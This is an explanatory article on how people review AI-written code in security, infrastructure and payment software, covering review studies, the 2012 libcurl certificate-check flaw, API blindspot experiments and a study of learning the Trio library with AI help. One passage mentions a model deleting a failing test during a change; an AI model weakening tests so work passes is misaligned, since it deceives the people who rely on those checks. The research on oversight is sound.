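# Human Code Review of AI-Generated Code in Security, Infrastructure and Financial Systems

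## What code review is and what changes when AI writes the code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it goes live. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group went through the code together in one room. Inspections found faults but took a lot of time, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018), a study of the practice at Google, reports that most organisations have since moved to a lighter process. Today a reviewer usually reads the change alone, on screen, at a convenient time, and types comments next to the relevant lines.

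Until a few years ago, a person nearly always wrote the code under review. In 2026 a language model often writes it, and the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely. How much the reviewer can catch depends on what they know, above all about the ready-made code that the new code calls.

### From request to live system

An online shop that lists its prices in euros might want to show them in dollars too. A developer could write the dozen or so lines of code that fetch the day's exchange rate from a bank's computer and multiply each price by it. Or the developer could give the task to a coding agent, an AI system that can read the shop's existing code, edit the files and submit the result on its own.

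From here on, both versions go through the same process. The author, whether a person or an AI, opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review. The review tool shows which lines were added and removed. Automated checks usually run before anyone reviews the change. Some confirm that the code compiles and run the team's automated tests, which call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Others, called static analysis tools, scan the code for known bad patterns without running it.

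Then a person reads the change. At Google, according to Sadowski and colleagues, the author first looks over the change and the automatic analysis results, then sends it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author changes the code or replies. Once all comments are resolved, a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me", and the author can merge it into the shared code. Some automatic checks block the merge if they fail, unless the developer explicitly overrides them. The last step is deployment, when the new version goes onto the machines that serve customers and the shop's visitors see dollar prices.

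Review of this kind was a light check even when people wrote all the code. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes made by Google's developers between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median time from start to finish was under four hours. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of corrections. Reviewers approved most changes without comment. Such silent approvals are hard to interpret from outside, because a reviewer who studied every line and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who barely looked.

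### Libraries, APIs and contracts

The shop's developer will use a library, which is ready-made code that a program can call, to communicate with the bank's computer over the internet. Requests is a popular library for this in the programming language Python. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and options through which a program uses it. For example, the developer can write `requests.get(address)` to fetch whatever is at a given internet address.

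A library's contract is the set of conditions its caller must meet and the behavior the caller can then rely on, whether or not anyone has written them down. The Requests library returns the response that the other computer sends, but it sets no time limit by default. If the bank's server accepts the call and then sends nothing, the shop's program may wait forever unless the caller has set a limit, as in `requests.get(address, timeout=5)`. Requests also returns an error page like any other response, so the caller has to check whether it received an exchange rate or an error.

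In the pull request, the line `requests.get(address)` reads almost like English. The tests pass because they replace the bank's server with a stand-in that answers at once. The fault is that the call leaves out the timeout option, so the reviewer sees no incorrect code. A reviewer who knows Requests will probably spot the omission in seconds, but others have little reason to stop at that line.

### What review is for

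Developers most often say they review code to find defects. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports a survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44% of whom gave finding defects as their top motive. Another 39% put code improvement first, which means making code tidier and more readable without changing whether it works.

The comments reviewers actually wrote were rather different. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 of them by hand. Improvements to the code made up 29%, and requests for explanation and the replies to them came second. Defects accounted for 14%, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition, and five of the 570 comments concerned security. These figures show where reviewers' attention went, but the 14% is not the share of faults that review catches, because the sample included only discussions with at least two comments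 and nobody counted the faults that reviewers missed.

Bacchelli and Bird suggest that reviewers found so few defects because they struggled to understand the code. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving its style. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one said that reviewers must first learn the files' "purpose, invariants, APIs, etc." (An invariant is a condition that the code must always keep true.) Most (82%) also said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which is typically deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. These are opinions, but they come from people who reviewed code every week, and they fit the pattern in the comments.

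Google started code review for different reasons. One of its first employees, who introduced the practice, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Another aim was for more than one person to be familiar with each piece of code, so that knowledge would stay when people left. *Critique*, a chapter about Google's review tool by its engineers Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, still gives readability and ease of maintenance as the main goal. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 developers whose changes had just been reviewed, all 44 called code review at Google valuable, and two said the comments had found a bug.

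So review spreads knowledge in both directions. The programmers at Microsoft said authors and reviewers teach each other how to use APIs, how the system fits together and what the team's conventions are. Developers in their first year at Google received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, as one would expect if review also serves as training.

Code review also assigns responsibility, because an approval records that a second person accepted the change. Managers at Microsoft wanted to be sure that nobody could secretly alter the product. DX, a firm that studies developers' productivity, quotes a reviewer who would not hand the final review to an AI system because "my approval puts my name on it".

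### Safety-critical software

In some industries the second reader is a formal requirement. In engineering standards, a safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The standards grade systems by how bad a failure could be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels". The aviation standard DO-178C grades software from level A, where a fault could contribute to the loss of an aircraft, down to level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. The grade determines how much checking the software needs. At levels A and B, for instance, someone other than the developer must verify that the code meets its detailed requirements, though a suitable tool may do this instead.

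Most of the software that guards passwords, runs data centres or moves money falls outside these standards, although the controls of a power station are covered. A flaw in an encryption library can expose the private messages of millions of people, even though it injures nobody directly. A fault in a payment system can empty accounts, and a bad change to a cloud provider's network can cut off hospitals and shops. From here on, "safety-critical" has a wider sense and refers to security, infrastructure and financial software in which a single missed fault can seriously harm many people, either physically or through their money, their data or the services they depend on. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a certifying authority, but the maintainers of an encryption library often answer to no such body, so the approval of a pull request may be the only time a second person examines the code.

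### When a model is the author

Estimates of how much code models write vary widely by source. For the second quarter of 2026, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives an average of 51.9% across more than 400 companies, up from 27.4% a quarter earlier. The figure comes from developers' own estimates, and DX treats it as the share of coding work that people hand to AI, not as a count of lines. Because the share nearly doubled in three months, some of the rise may reflect how people answer the question. Companies that build AI report higher shares. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put it at 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said all of it was "approved by engineers". Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, told the US stock-market regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions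 to its code in September, but the filing does not define a contribution, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 code repositories behind the open-source packages on which most other software depends. In the first half of 2026, developers disclosed AI use in 4.13% of the changes to these repositories. This is a minimum because it excludes undisclosed use. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but these data don't show how much of the rise came from more AI use rather than more disclosure.

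When a person writes a change, at least one human has thought about it before review, perhaps badly, and the reviewer can ask that person about it. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author face to face in 20% to 40% of cases. When a model writes the change, the developer who submits it may have read every line, skimmed it, or typed a one-sentence prompt and submitted the result unread, and the pull request looks much the same in each case.

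The reviewer can question the model. A guide to reviewing AI-generated code from GitHub, a code-hosting company, includes a suggested prompt for asking the model why it deleted a failing test. The answers can be useful, but they are also generated text, and the reviewer has to check them against the code. If the reviewer of the shop's change asks why the call to the bank has no time limit, the response may be that the bank's server is reliable, or it may be an apology and a new time limit. Neither response gives the reviewer a developer's reason for omitting the limit, because nobody at the shop decided to omit it.

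There is some evidence that reviewers ask less about AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code sought to understand the code or help others understand it, compared with 17% of their comments on code from AI agents. Agents may explain their changes better, or people may stop asking when no colleague will answer, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

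Reviewers say they have become warier when AI writes the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-authored ones. The share who would block a change while they still had doubts about it rose from 19.4% for human authors to 43.9% for AI. Unclear ownership, meaning doubt about who will answer for the code and maintain it, was a reason to pause for 14.6% with human-authored changes and 29.3% with AI-authored ones. However, 55.2% counted working through the critical cases in their heads as sufficient evidence for an AI-authored change, compared with 28.5% for a human-authored one. What reviewers say in a survey may also differ from what they do when they have a long queue. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment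 with 385 developers in which labelling code as human or AI made no statistically supported difference to what they accepted.

Reviewers can reason through the critical cases only as well as they understand the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI review tools and has an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with the doubts practitioners reported in the independent survey.

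*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from that survey, treats review as an unwritten bargain. The contributor makes a change easy to review by keeping it small, explaining it and testing it, and the reviewer gives it limited attention in return. Models make changes easier to produce, so more of them arrive, and if nobody has explained or tested a change, that work passes to the reviewer. Many projects now try to make contributors do their part. The paper cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found rules on AI use in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories they examined on GitHub. Of those rules, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 74% require a human to be involved. Requiring human involvement gives the reviewer a person to ask, but that person may not know what Requests does when a server stops answering.

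## What a reviewer cannot see without knowing the library

The shop's code was missing a time limit. A faulty line that looks like a precaution can be harder to spot than a missing line. One well-documented case comes from payment software that people wrote long before models could code.

### How two payment kits disabled a security check

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, studied how programs other than web browsers check that they have connected to the right computer. These programs included kits that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending customers' payment details to the two companies.

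The connections used SSL, the encryption protocol behind secure websites (its successor is TLS). Encryption doesn't help if the program has connected to an impostor, so the server first presents a certificate, an electronic document that ties it to a name such as paypal.com. The program then has to check that a trusted authority vouches for the certificate and that the name in it belongs to the intended server. A program that skips the name check will accept a genuine certificate for any domain, and anyone can get one for a domain they own. An attacker who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot could therefore redirect the shop's connection to another server, present a certificate for their own domain and read the card numbers.

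The kits in question used the web language PHP and libcurl, a popular library for transferring data. Two libcurl options control the checks. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` turns the check on the issuing authority on or off, and it is on by default. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the name check and takes a number. In 2012, 0 meant no check, 1 meant that the certificate had to contain some name, and 2 meant that the name had to match the server's. The default was 2. Amazon's kit set both options:

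```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

The `VERIFYPEER` line does what it appears to do, though it only repeats the default. In the `VERIFYHOST` line, PHP silently converts `true` to 1 because libcurl takes a number. This replaces the safe default of 2, so the program accepts a genuine certificate for any name. Georgiev and colleagues tested programs by redirecting their connections to a simulated attack server, whose certificates included a valid one for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Amazon also supplied a tool for checking that a payment notice came from Amazon, and a very similar fault in it may have let attackers shop without paying.

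PayPal's kit had previously switched both checks off. On 27 April 2012 the company released a repair, which would look like this in a pull request:

```diff
- curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, FALSE);
- curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, FALSE);
+ curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, TRUE);
+ curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, TRUE);
```

A reviewer would see two security checks going from off to on. The change made the program reject certificates that no trusted authority had issued, but the program still accepted a genuine certificate for the wrong name. Deleting both lines would have been safer than changing them, though nothing in the change suggests that. To spot the problem, the reviewer had to know that the option for checking names takes a number, that PHP turns `TRUE` into 1, and that 1 doesn't make the library check that the name matches.

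Ordinary tests would not have helped much either, because PayPal's real server has a valid certificate and the connection works. Georgiev and colleagues argue that proper testing should have exposed most of the faults they found. A test with a certificate for the wrong name would have exposed this one, but someone has to suspect the problem before writing that test.

Georgiev and colleagues mainly blamed the library's design, calling the interface "almost perversely bad" because two options with similar names take different kinds of value. Daniel Stenberg, libcurl's lead developer, replied in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012) that the interface had worked this way for over ten years without objection, and that the researchers had done nothing to get it fixed before they published. The manual told developers to keep the value at 2 in production, but PHP's own developers had made the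 same mistake. geissert (2012) reported in *Can't enable hostname validation when using curl stream wrappers* that one of PHP's built-in features set the option to 1 and gave programmers no way to choose 2. Another PHP developer, ircmaxell (2012), warned in *Curl silently accepts boolean true for SSL_VERIFYHOST* that the resulting security issues are "very hard to find by reading code", which is most of what a reviewer does.

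The library has since changed twice. The documentation from curl, the project that maintains libcurl, gives three different effects for the value 1:

| libcurl version | Effect of setting the option to 1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 7.28.0 | Accepts a certificate for any name |
| 7.28.1 (November 2012) to 7.65.3 | Returns an error and leaves the setting as it was, normally 2 |
| 7.66.0 onwards | Same as 2, so the name must match |

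The 2012 repair broke some programs that had nothing to do with payments. PHP lets a program supply its libcurl options as a list and sets them one at a time, so once the value 1 caused an error, PHP stopped and skipped the remaining options. *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST* (blueness, 2012) describes a case in which one of the skipped options requested the response's header (the technical information before the page itself). The program later cut off what should have been the header and lost the beginning of the page. PHP's developers then made PHP convert 1 to 2 and print a notice. A user named steven soon included that notice in an error report about MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, whose code had also used the value 1.

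Amazon's line is safe with a current version of libcurl, so a reviewer who remembers only the 2012 warning would object to harmless code. A reviewer who has read only today's manual might approve the line for an old server where it is dangerous.

### What a call does not show

Documentation covers part of a library's contract. *What should developers be aware of?* (2012) uses the term "API directives" for the sentences in documentation that alert developers to constraints and guidelines. Developers learn other parts of the contract from the library's code, or when something breaks. The reviewer sees only the call, which can lack at least seven kinds of information.

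A function's return value may not mean what it seems to. Lynx, a text-only web browser, used the library GnuTLS to check certificates. The GnuTLS function returned a negative number for some failures, but for others, including a certificate from an unknown issuer, it returned 0 and recorded the problem in a separate variable. Lynx checked that variable only when the number was negative, so it accepted certificates that no trusted authority had issued. Its code contained an error message for this case, which a reviewer could easily have taken as proof that the programmer had handled it.

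A reviewer can't see a library's defaults in the calling code because the caller doesn't write them. In 2012, Python's standard module for opening web addresses, urllib, did not check certificates, so programs had to do it themselves. The documentation warned of this in a bright pink box, yet Georgiev and colleagues found high-security programs that relied on the module.

Some functions work only if the program makes certain calls in a certain order. Java's `Cipher` class encrypts data piece by piece and holds back some bytes until it has a full block. The program must finish by calling `doFinal()`, or the end of the data will be missing. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used this example in an experiment on how developers read such code. Each line of the faulty version is correct by itself, so the reviewer has to notice that the call to `doFinal()` is missing.

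It may also be unclear which layer of software performs a check. Java's `HttpsURLConnection` compares the name in the certificate with the server's name, but the lower-level `SSLSocketFactory` leaves that to the calling program, and the warning about this was deep in a reference guide. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used library, used `SSLSocketFactory` without adding the check. Other libraries used HttpClient, and applications used those libraries. A reviewer of such an application could know the library it called very well and still miss a gap two layers further down.

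Confusing units is a simpler mistake. The Requests library takes `timeout` in seconds, while the JavaScript library axios takes it in milliseconds. Someone used to axios could write `timeout=5000` in the shop's Python code to mean five seconds. If the bank's server then stopped responding, the shop's program could wait 83 minutes.

A function may behave differently when something fails. Java's `File.deleteOnExit()` deletes a temporary file when the program ends normally. If the program crashes or someone kills it, the file stays on the disk with any private data it holds.

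Finally, the same call can do different things in different versions. In Python 3, `input()` returns the text a user types, but in Python 2 it runs that text as code, so a user could take over the machine. Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this function in a later version of the same experiment, reported in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*. Version 4 of HttpClient added the missing name check, but years later some software built on the library still shipped with version 3.

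A reviewer could look up every call, but a change may contain dozens, and searching takes some knowledge. Ko and Riche (2011) asked developers to determine whether two requirements were feasible with networking protocols and platforms that most of them did not know. Developers who did not know the underlying concepts struggled to write useful queries and to judge whether the pages they found were relevant.

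### The API blindspot experiments

Oliveira and colleagues define an API blindspot as a misconception about a function that leads a developer to violate its recommended use and possibly introduce a security flaw. They gave each of 109 developers (70 professionals and 39 students) six short Java programs, or "puzzles", four of which contained a function that often causes blindspots. For each puzzle, the developers described what the code did and answered a multiple-choice question. On the blindspot puzzles, this question tested whether they had noticed the danger, without mentioning security. The participants knew only that the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code.

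At least one puzzle explicitly asked participants to review a method, `setDate`, which changes the date on a web server by adding whatever text it receives to the Windows command `DATE`. The method never checks that the text is a date. If a caller sends `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, Windows changes the date and then shuts the server down. The correct answer, of the five options, was that the method might do more than change the date.

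Brun and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Java study, repeated it with 129 Python developers and 22 new puzzles.

| Study | Developers | Correct on ordinary puzzles | Correct on blindspot puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 109 | 46% | 29% |
| Python | 129 | 74% | 36% |

The results on blindspot puzzles are poor, given that guessing among five answers would be right 20% of the time. The Python participants were free to consult outside resources, and they could have run the code, though none reported doing so. This freedom made the task closer to a real review than to a memory test.

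Some of the gap may have other causes, because the two kinds of puzzle contained different code. When Oliveira and colleagues split the Java results by type of function, a clear gap remained for input and output, such as reading and writing files, but accuracy on encryption and text handling was about the same with and without a blindspot. That breakdown is unreliable, since the Java set had only one text-handling puzzle without a blindspot. In Python the gap appeared for all three types.

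After each puzzle, the Java developers rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On average they were 0.11 points less confident about blindspot puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Python study found no significant difference either, although Brun and colleagues judged the combined data too weak to settle the question. So neither study showed that developers felt much less sure about the puzzles they more often got wrong. This matters for review because a reviewer who has no doubts has little reason to check the manual.

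Years of programming, breadth of technical knowledge and skill in the language did not predict accuracy on blindspot puzzles in either study. The Java estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect of experience in either direction, but the Python analysis more firmly favours no effect. Brun and colleagues conclude that having one experienced developer review all production code is not a sufficient safeguard. Long-term memory was the only mental ability that predicted success in the Python study. The researchers suggest that people with better memories may recall earlier trouble with the same functions, but they did not test this.

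General experience, however, is a poor measure of how well someone knows a library. A developer can write Java for fifteen years without using the function behind `setDate`. Participants also rated their familiarity with the functions in each puzzle, and they did not rate blindspot puzzles as less familiar. Brun and colleagues conclude that familiarity had no effect on success, but the analysis doesn't quite show this because it didn't test whether people who knew a particular function did better on that puzzle. Self-ratings could not fully settle that question, since someone with a blindspot may feel familiar with the function.

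The experiments show that developers often misread calls whose contracts they misunderstand, but they do not prove that teaching the contract fixes the problem. Neither study taught people a library and then measured how well they reviewed code that used it. An experiment with the Python library Trio measured how well developers learned the library with and without AI help, but participants did not review other people's changes.

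The closest evidence comes from Dekel and Herbsleb (2009), who built eMoose, a tool that highlights calls whose documentation contains directives. In a controlled study, developers who used it were more successful at fixing bugs in code they had been given. This suggests that knowing the contract helps, at least when the information appears at the call. But the participants were fixing bugs, and a reviewer often has no reason to suspect one.

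### Reviewers who know the code

Other researchers have compared reviewers who know a piece of code with reviewers who don't. They studied familiarity with a project's own files and did not measure knowledge of libraries, so their results are only indirect evidence of how knowing a library affects review.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that when reviewers at Microsoft were new to a part of the code, code authors found only 33% of their comments useful. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. Reviewers evidently learn fast, but a useful comment need not be about a fault, and few of the Microsoft comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were.

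In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) examined six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, and recorded which modules had defects after release. They counted a developer as lacking expertise in a module if that person had written no more than 5% of its recent changes and done no more than 5% of the reviewing. Modules were more likely to have defects when such developers made up a larger share of the people working on them, even after the researchers controlled for each module's size and how much it had changed.

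People who had written little of a module but reviewed a lot of it did not fit this pattern, and modules without defects tended to have many such reviewers. This suggests that people can learn a module by reading it as well as by writing it, which is encouraging if models will do most of the writing. The study can't show cause and effect, though, because a module that many people touch briefly may have defects for other reasons.

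*Investigating code review quality* reports that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla introduced bugs, and that review quality was associated with the reviewer's experience and workload. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), Mozilla developers agreed almost unanimously that experience matters and said superficial reviews come from unfamiliarity with the code.

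*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found contrary evidence in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It compared reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one. Reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss the flaw, which surprised the researchers. This may be because experienced reviewers get the hardest changes or have less time for each one. The study also measured general reviewing experience, not familiarity with the code under review. Reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when a change touched more files and directories.

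*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports a related finding that defects are hard to find when the information needed to recognise them is spread across the software. In the PayPal case, the missing information was in another project's manual and in PHP's rules for converting values. If reviewers struggle with project files they don't know, they will probably do worse with a library whose code is outside the project. This is an inference, but the Microsoft and Qt results make it reasonable.

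### Where models get libraries wrong

Models learn libraries mostly from existing code, much of which uses old versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that measured how often models used deprecated functions, which a library still offers but its makers advise against using and may remove. The rate was 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Wang and colleagues attributed this to outdated knowledge from training and a lack of current information about the functions when the models wrote the code.

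Asking for a particular version doesn't solve the problem. On GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark that has models write code for a specified version of a library, even leading models of the time succeeded in only 48% to 51% of cases. Supplying the right documentation helps, and looking it up first raised success by up to 13.5% on Rust functions that the models had not seen before. But even with the documentation, a model may follow what it learned in training.

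Models also use library code that doesn't exist. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria and Pârțachi, 2026) studies models moving Android code from an old API to a new one. The model often identifies the right replacement function but invents the code needed to call it, including imports, constructors (functions that create an object) and constants that appear nowhere in the documentation. The paper's tool extracts each name from the generated code and looks it up in a database made from the documentation. In a preliminary evaluation, it found the invented names with far fewer false alarms than the usual measures or an AI judge.

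A tool can do this well because a name either exists or it doesn't. Coding agents can also catch many of these errors by running the code, since a call to a missing function normally stops the program with an error. Models have also improved a great deal since the older measurements. The rates in finished pull requests today are therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower.

Running the code helps less when the call works. Python raises no error for a missing time limit, and PHP accepted `true` for years. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of generated code that writes to a file without checking that the directory exists. If the directory exists on the agent's machine, the code runs and the tests pass, but the code fails later on a server where nobody has created the directory. This failure can happen without an attacker, but models also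 misuse security libraries and invent packages, which can let an attacker in.

It is not clear whether models break such ordinary contracts more often than people do. *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (2024) offers a rough human baseline. It found API misuses in about 8% of the Stack Overflow questions and GitHub code changes it examined, all involving five popular Python data libraries. The study left out deprecated functions, which would have raised the figure considerably, and any misuse that could not be reproduced. Its rate can't be compared with the one from Wang and colleagues, because it is a share of discussions and code changes, while they measured deprecated functions in generated code. Reviewers have no good figure for how often an AI-written call to a data library runs without an error but returns the wrong result.

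## How coding with AI affects what developers learn about a library

Developers learn much of a library's contract when their own code breaks. Someone whose program once hung because a call had no timeout will probably check for one in a colleague's code. If a model writes the calls and fixes its own errors, a developer can finish the same work without that experience, and may later have to review other code that uses the library.

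In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less about a new library when an AI assistant helps them use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme.

### What Trio does when a task fails

The library was Trio, which lets a Python program run several tasks at once when each spends most of its time waiting, for instance for a reply over the internet. A Trio program starts its tasks inside a "nursery", a block of code that doesn't end until every task in it has ended. The online shop could use one to fetch three exchange rates together:

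```python
async def fetch(currency):
    rates[currency] = await ask_bank(currency)

async def update_rates():
    try:
        async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
            for currency in ["USD", "GBP", "JPY"]:
                nursery.start_soon(fetch, currency)
    except* BankError:
        log("One rate is missing")
    save(rates)
```

Suppose the dollar rate arrives after a tenth of a second, the request for the yen rate fails a moment later, and the pound rate hasn't arrived yet. When a task fails with an error that it doesn't handle itself, Trio cancels the other tasks in the nursery, waits for them to stop, and then passes the error to the surrounding code. So the program abandons the request for the pound rate, logs that one rate is missing, and saves only the dollar rate. A reviewer would see code that seems to handle a failure by recording it and saving the other rates.

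Trio does this deliberately, so that no task keeps running unnoticed after another has failed. A reviewer who knows asyncio, Python's built-in equivalent, may not expect this, because asyncio's older `gather` function leaves the other tasks running by default. Tests could easily miss the fault too. Trio can stop a task only where the task waits, so if a test replaces the bank with a stand-in that answers at once, the other two tasks finish anyway.

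The repair is to handle the error inside the task, before it reaches the nursery:

```python
async def fetch(currency):
    try:
        rates[currency] = await ask_bank(currency)
    except BankError:
        log(f"No rate for {currency}")
```

The first version looks correct to someone who doesn't know the rule about cancellation. Shen and Tamkin tested seven Trio concepts, including how errors spread from one task to another.

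### The experiment

The 52 participants used Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Anthropic's summary of the study calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone got written instructions with examples and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. Participants then took a 14-question quiz worth 27 points, for which they could not use AI.

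Shen and Tamkin wanted the quiz to measure the skills people need to oversee code written by AI. They used three of four kinds of question that are common in computing courses. Debugging questions test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, and one of them showed code that opened a nursery incorrectly. Code-reading questions test whether someone can work out what code does before it goes live, for example when each of several tasks starts and finishes. Conceptual questions test whether someone knows how the library is meant to work, which they need in order to judge whether a model has used it properly.

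The researchers did not test code writing because participants would have lost points for syntax errors that are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query. They also expect writing code line by line to matter less as AI tools spread.

It took four pilot studies to get this design to work:

| Pilot | Participants | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 35% of the group without AI used it anyway | Stricter warnings |
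| B | 107 | About 25% still used it | A new recruitment platform, with screen recordings |
| C | 20 | People worked out answers by comparing quiz questions | Quiz split over several pages, and two tasks instead of five |
| D | 20 | Only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, and several struggled with basic Python syntax | Hints about syntax |

In the main experiment, the group without AI averaged 67% on the quiz and the AI group averaged 50%, according to Anthropic. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%, so the gap of 17 percentage points may be slightly too large. The difference is 0.738 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred if the assistant made no difference (p = 0.010). Each group had only 26 people, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. A rough calculation from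 the published figures gives a plausible range of 1 to 7 quiz points.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without AI. The AI group had been significantly faster in pilot D. The researchers then added syntax hints, which gave everyone some of the help that only the AI group had before, so the hints may partly explain the lack of a significant speed gain.

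Screen recordings suggest why the group without AI learned more. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors concerned Trio itself. A typical error is writing `start_soon(fetch("USD"))` instead of `start_soon(fetch, "USD")`. The first form calls the function too early, so Trio rejects it and the developer has to find out how Trio starts tasks. Shen and Tamkin think that solving such problems alone taught participants what the quiz tested. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of errors.

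### How people used the assistant

The AI group's average hides large differences. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its 26 members into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
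| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so people don't seem to learn much by retyping code.

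These results do not establish that developers can use AI freely as long as they ask for explanations. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, warns that the groups are too small to support conclusions on their own. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, raises the more basic objection that participants chose their own way of working. More capable or more motivated people may be the ones who ask for explanations, and they might have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic already acknowledges in its summary that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

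A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes, avoids this problem because the researchers assigned each person a kind of help. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary chat raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but those students later did 17% worse than the group without AI in an exam they took unaided. The students who got hints showed no detectable loss. Learning school mathematics is very different from learning Trio, but the result makes it more likely that the kind of help itself affects what people learn.

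### From the quiz to code review

Shen and Tamkin present their results as a warning about people's ability to oversee AI, but nobody in their experiment reviewed a pull request. People answering a debugging question already know there is a fault to find. A reviewer has to suspect one first, which developers in the API blindspot experiments often failed to do.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, which is most of what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and the 14 questions include only about five of each kind, too few to rank the three skills with any confidence. The result therefore only tentatively suggests that coding with AI does more harm to someone diagnosing a known failure than to someone reading a change before it goes live.

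The quiz also came minutes after the tasks and allowed no help, whereas a real reviewer can open the manual or ask a model what happens when one task in a nursery fails. But in the shop's code, the line that logs the missing rate makes that question seem already answered, so a reviewer may not look it up.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that developers who hand over their first work with a library to AI will probably know less about its contract straight afterwards than developers who worked it out themselves. They are then less prepared to review code that uses the library. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* quotes the commentator Tom Smykowski, who objects that the study shows only how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case here, because a reviewer who has never learned a library is the most likely to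 miss a broken contract.

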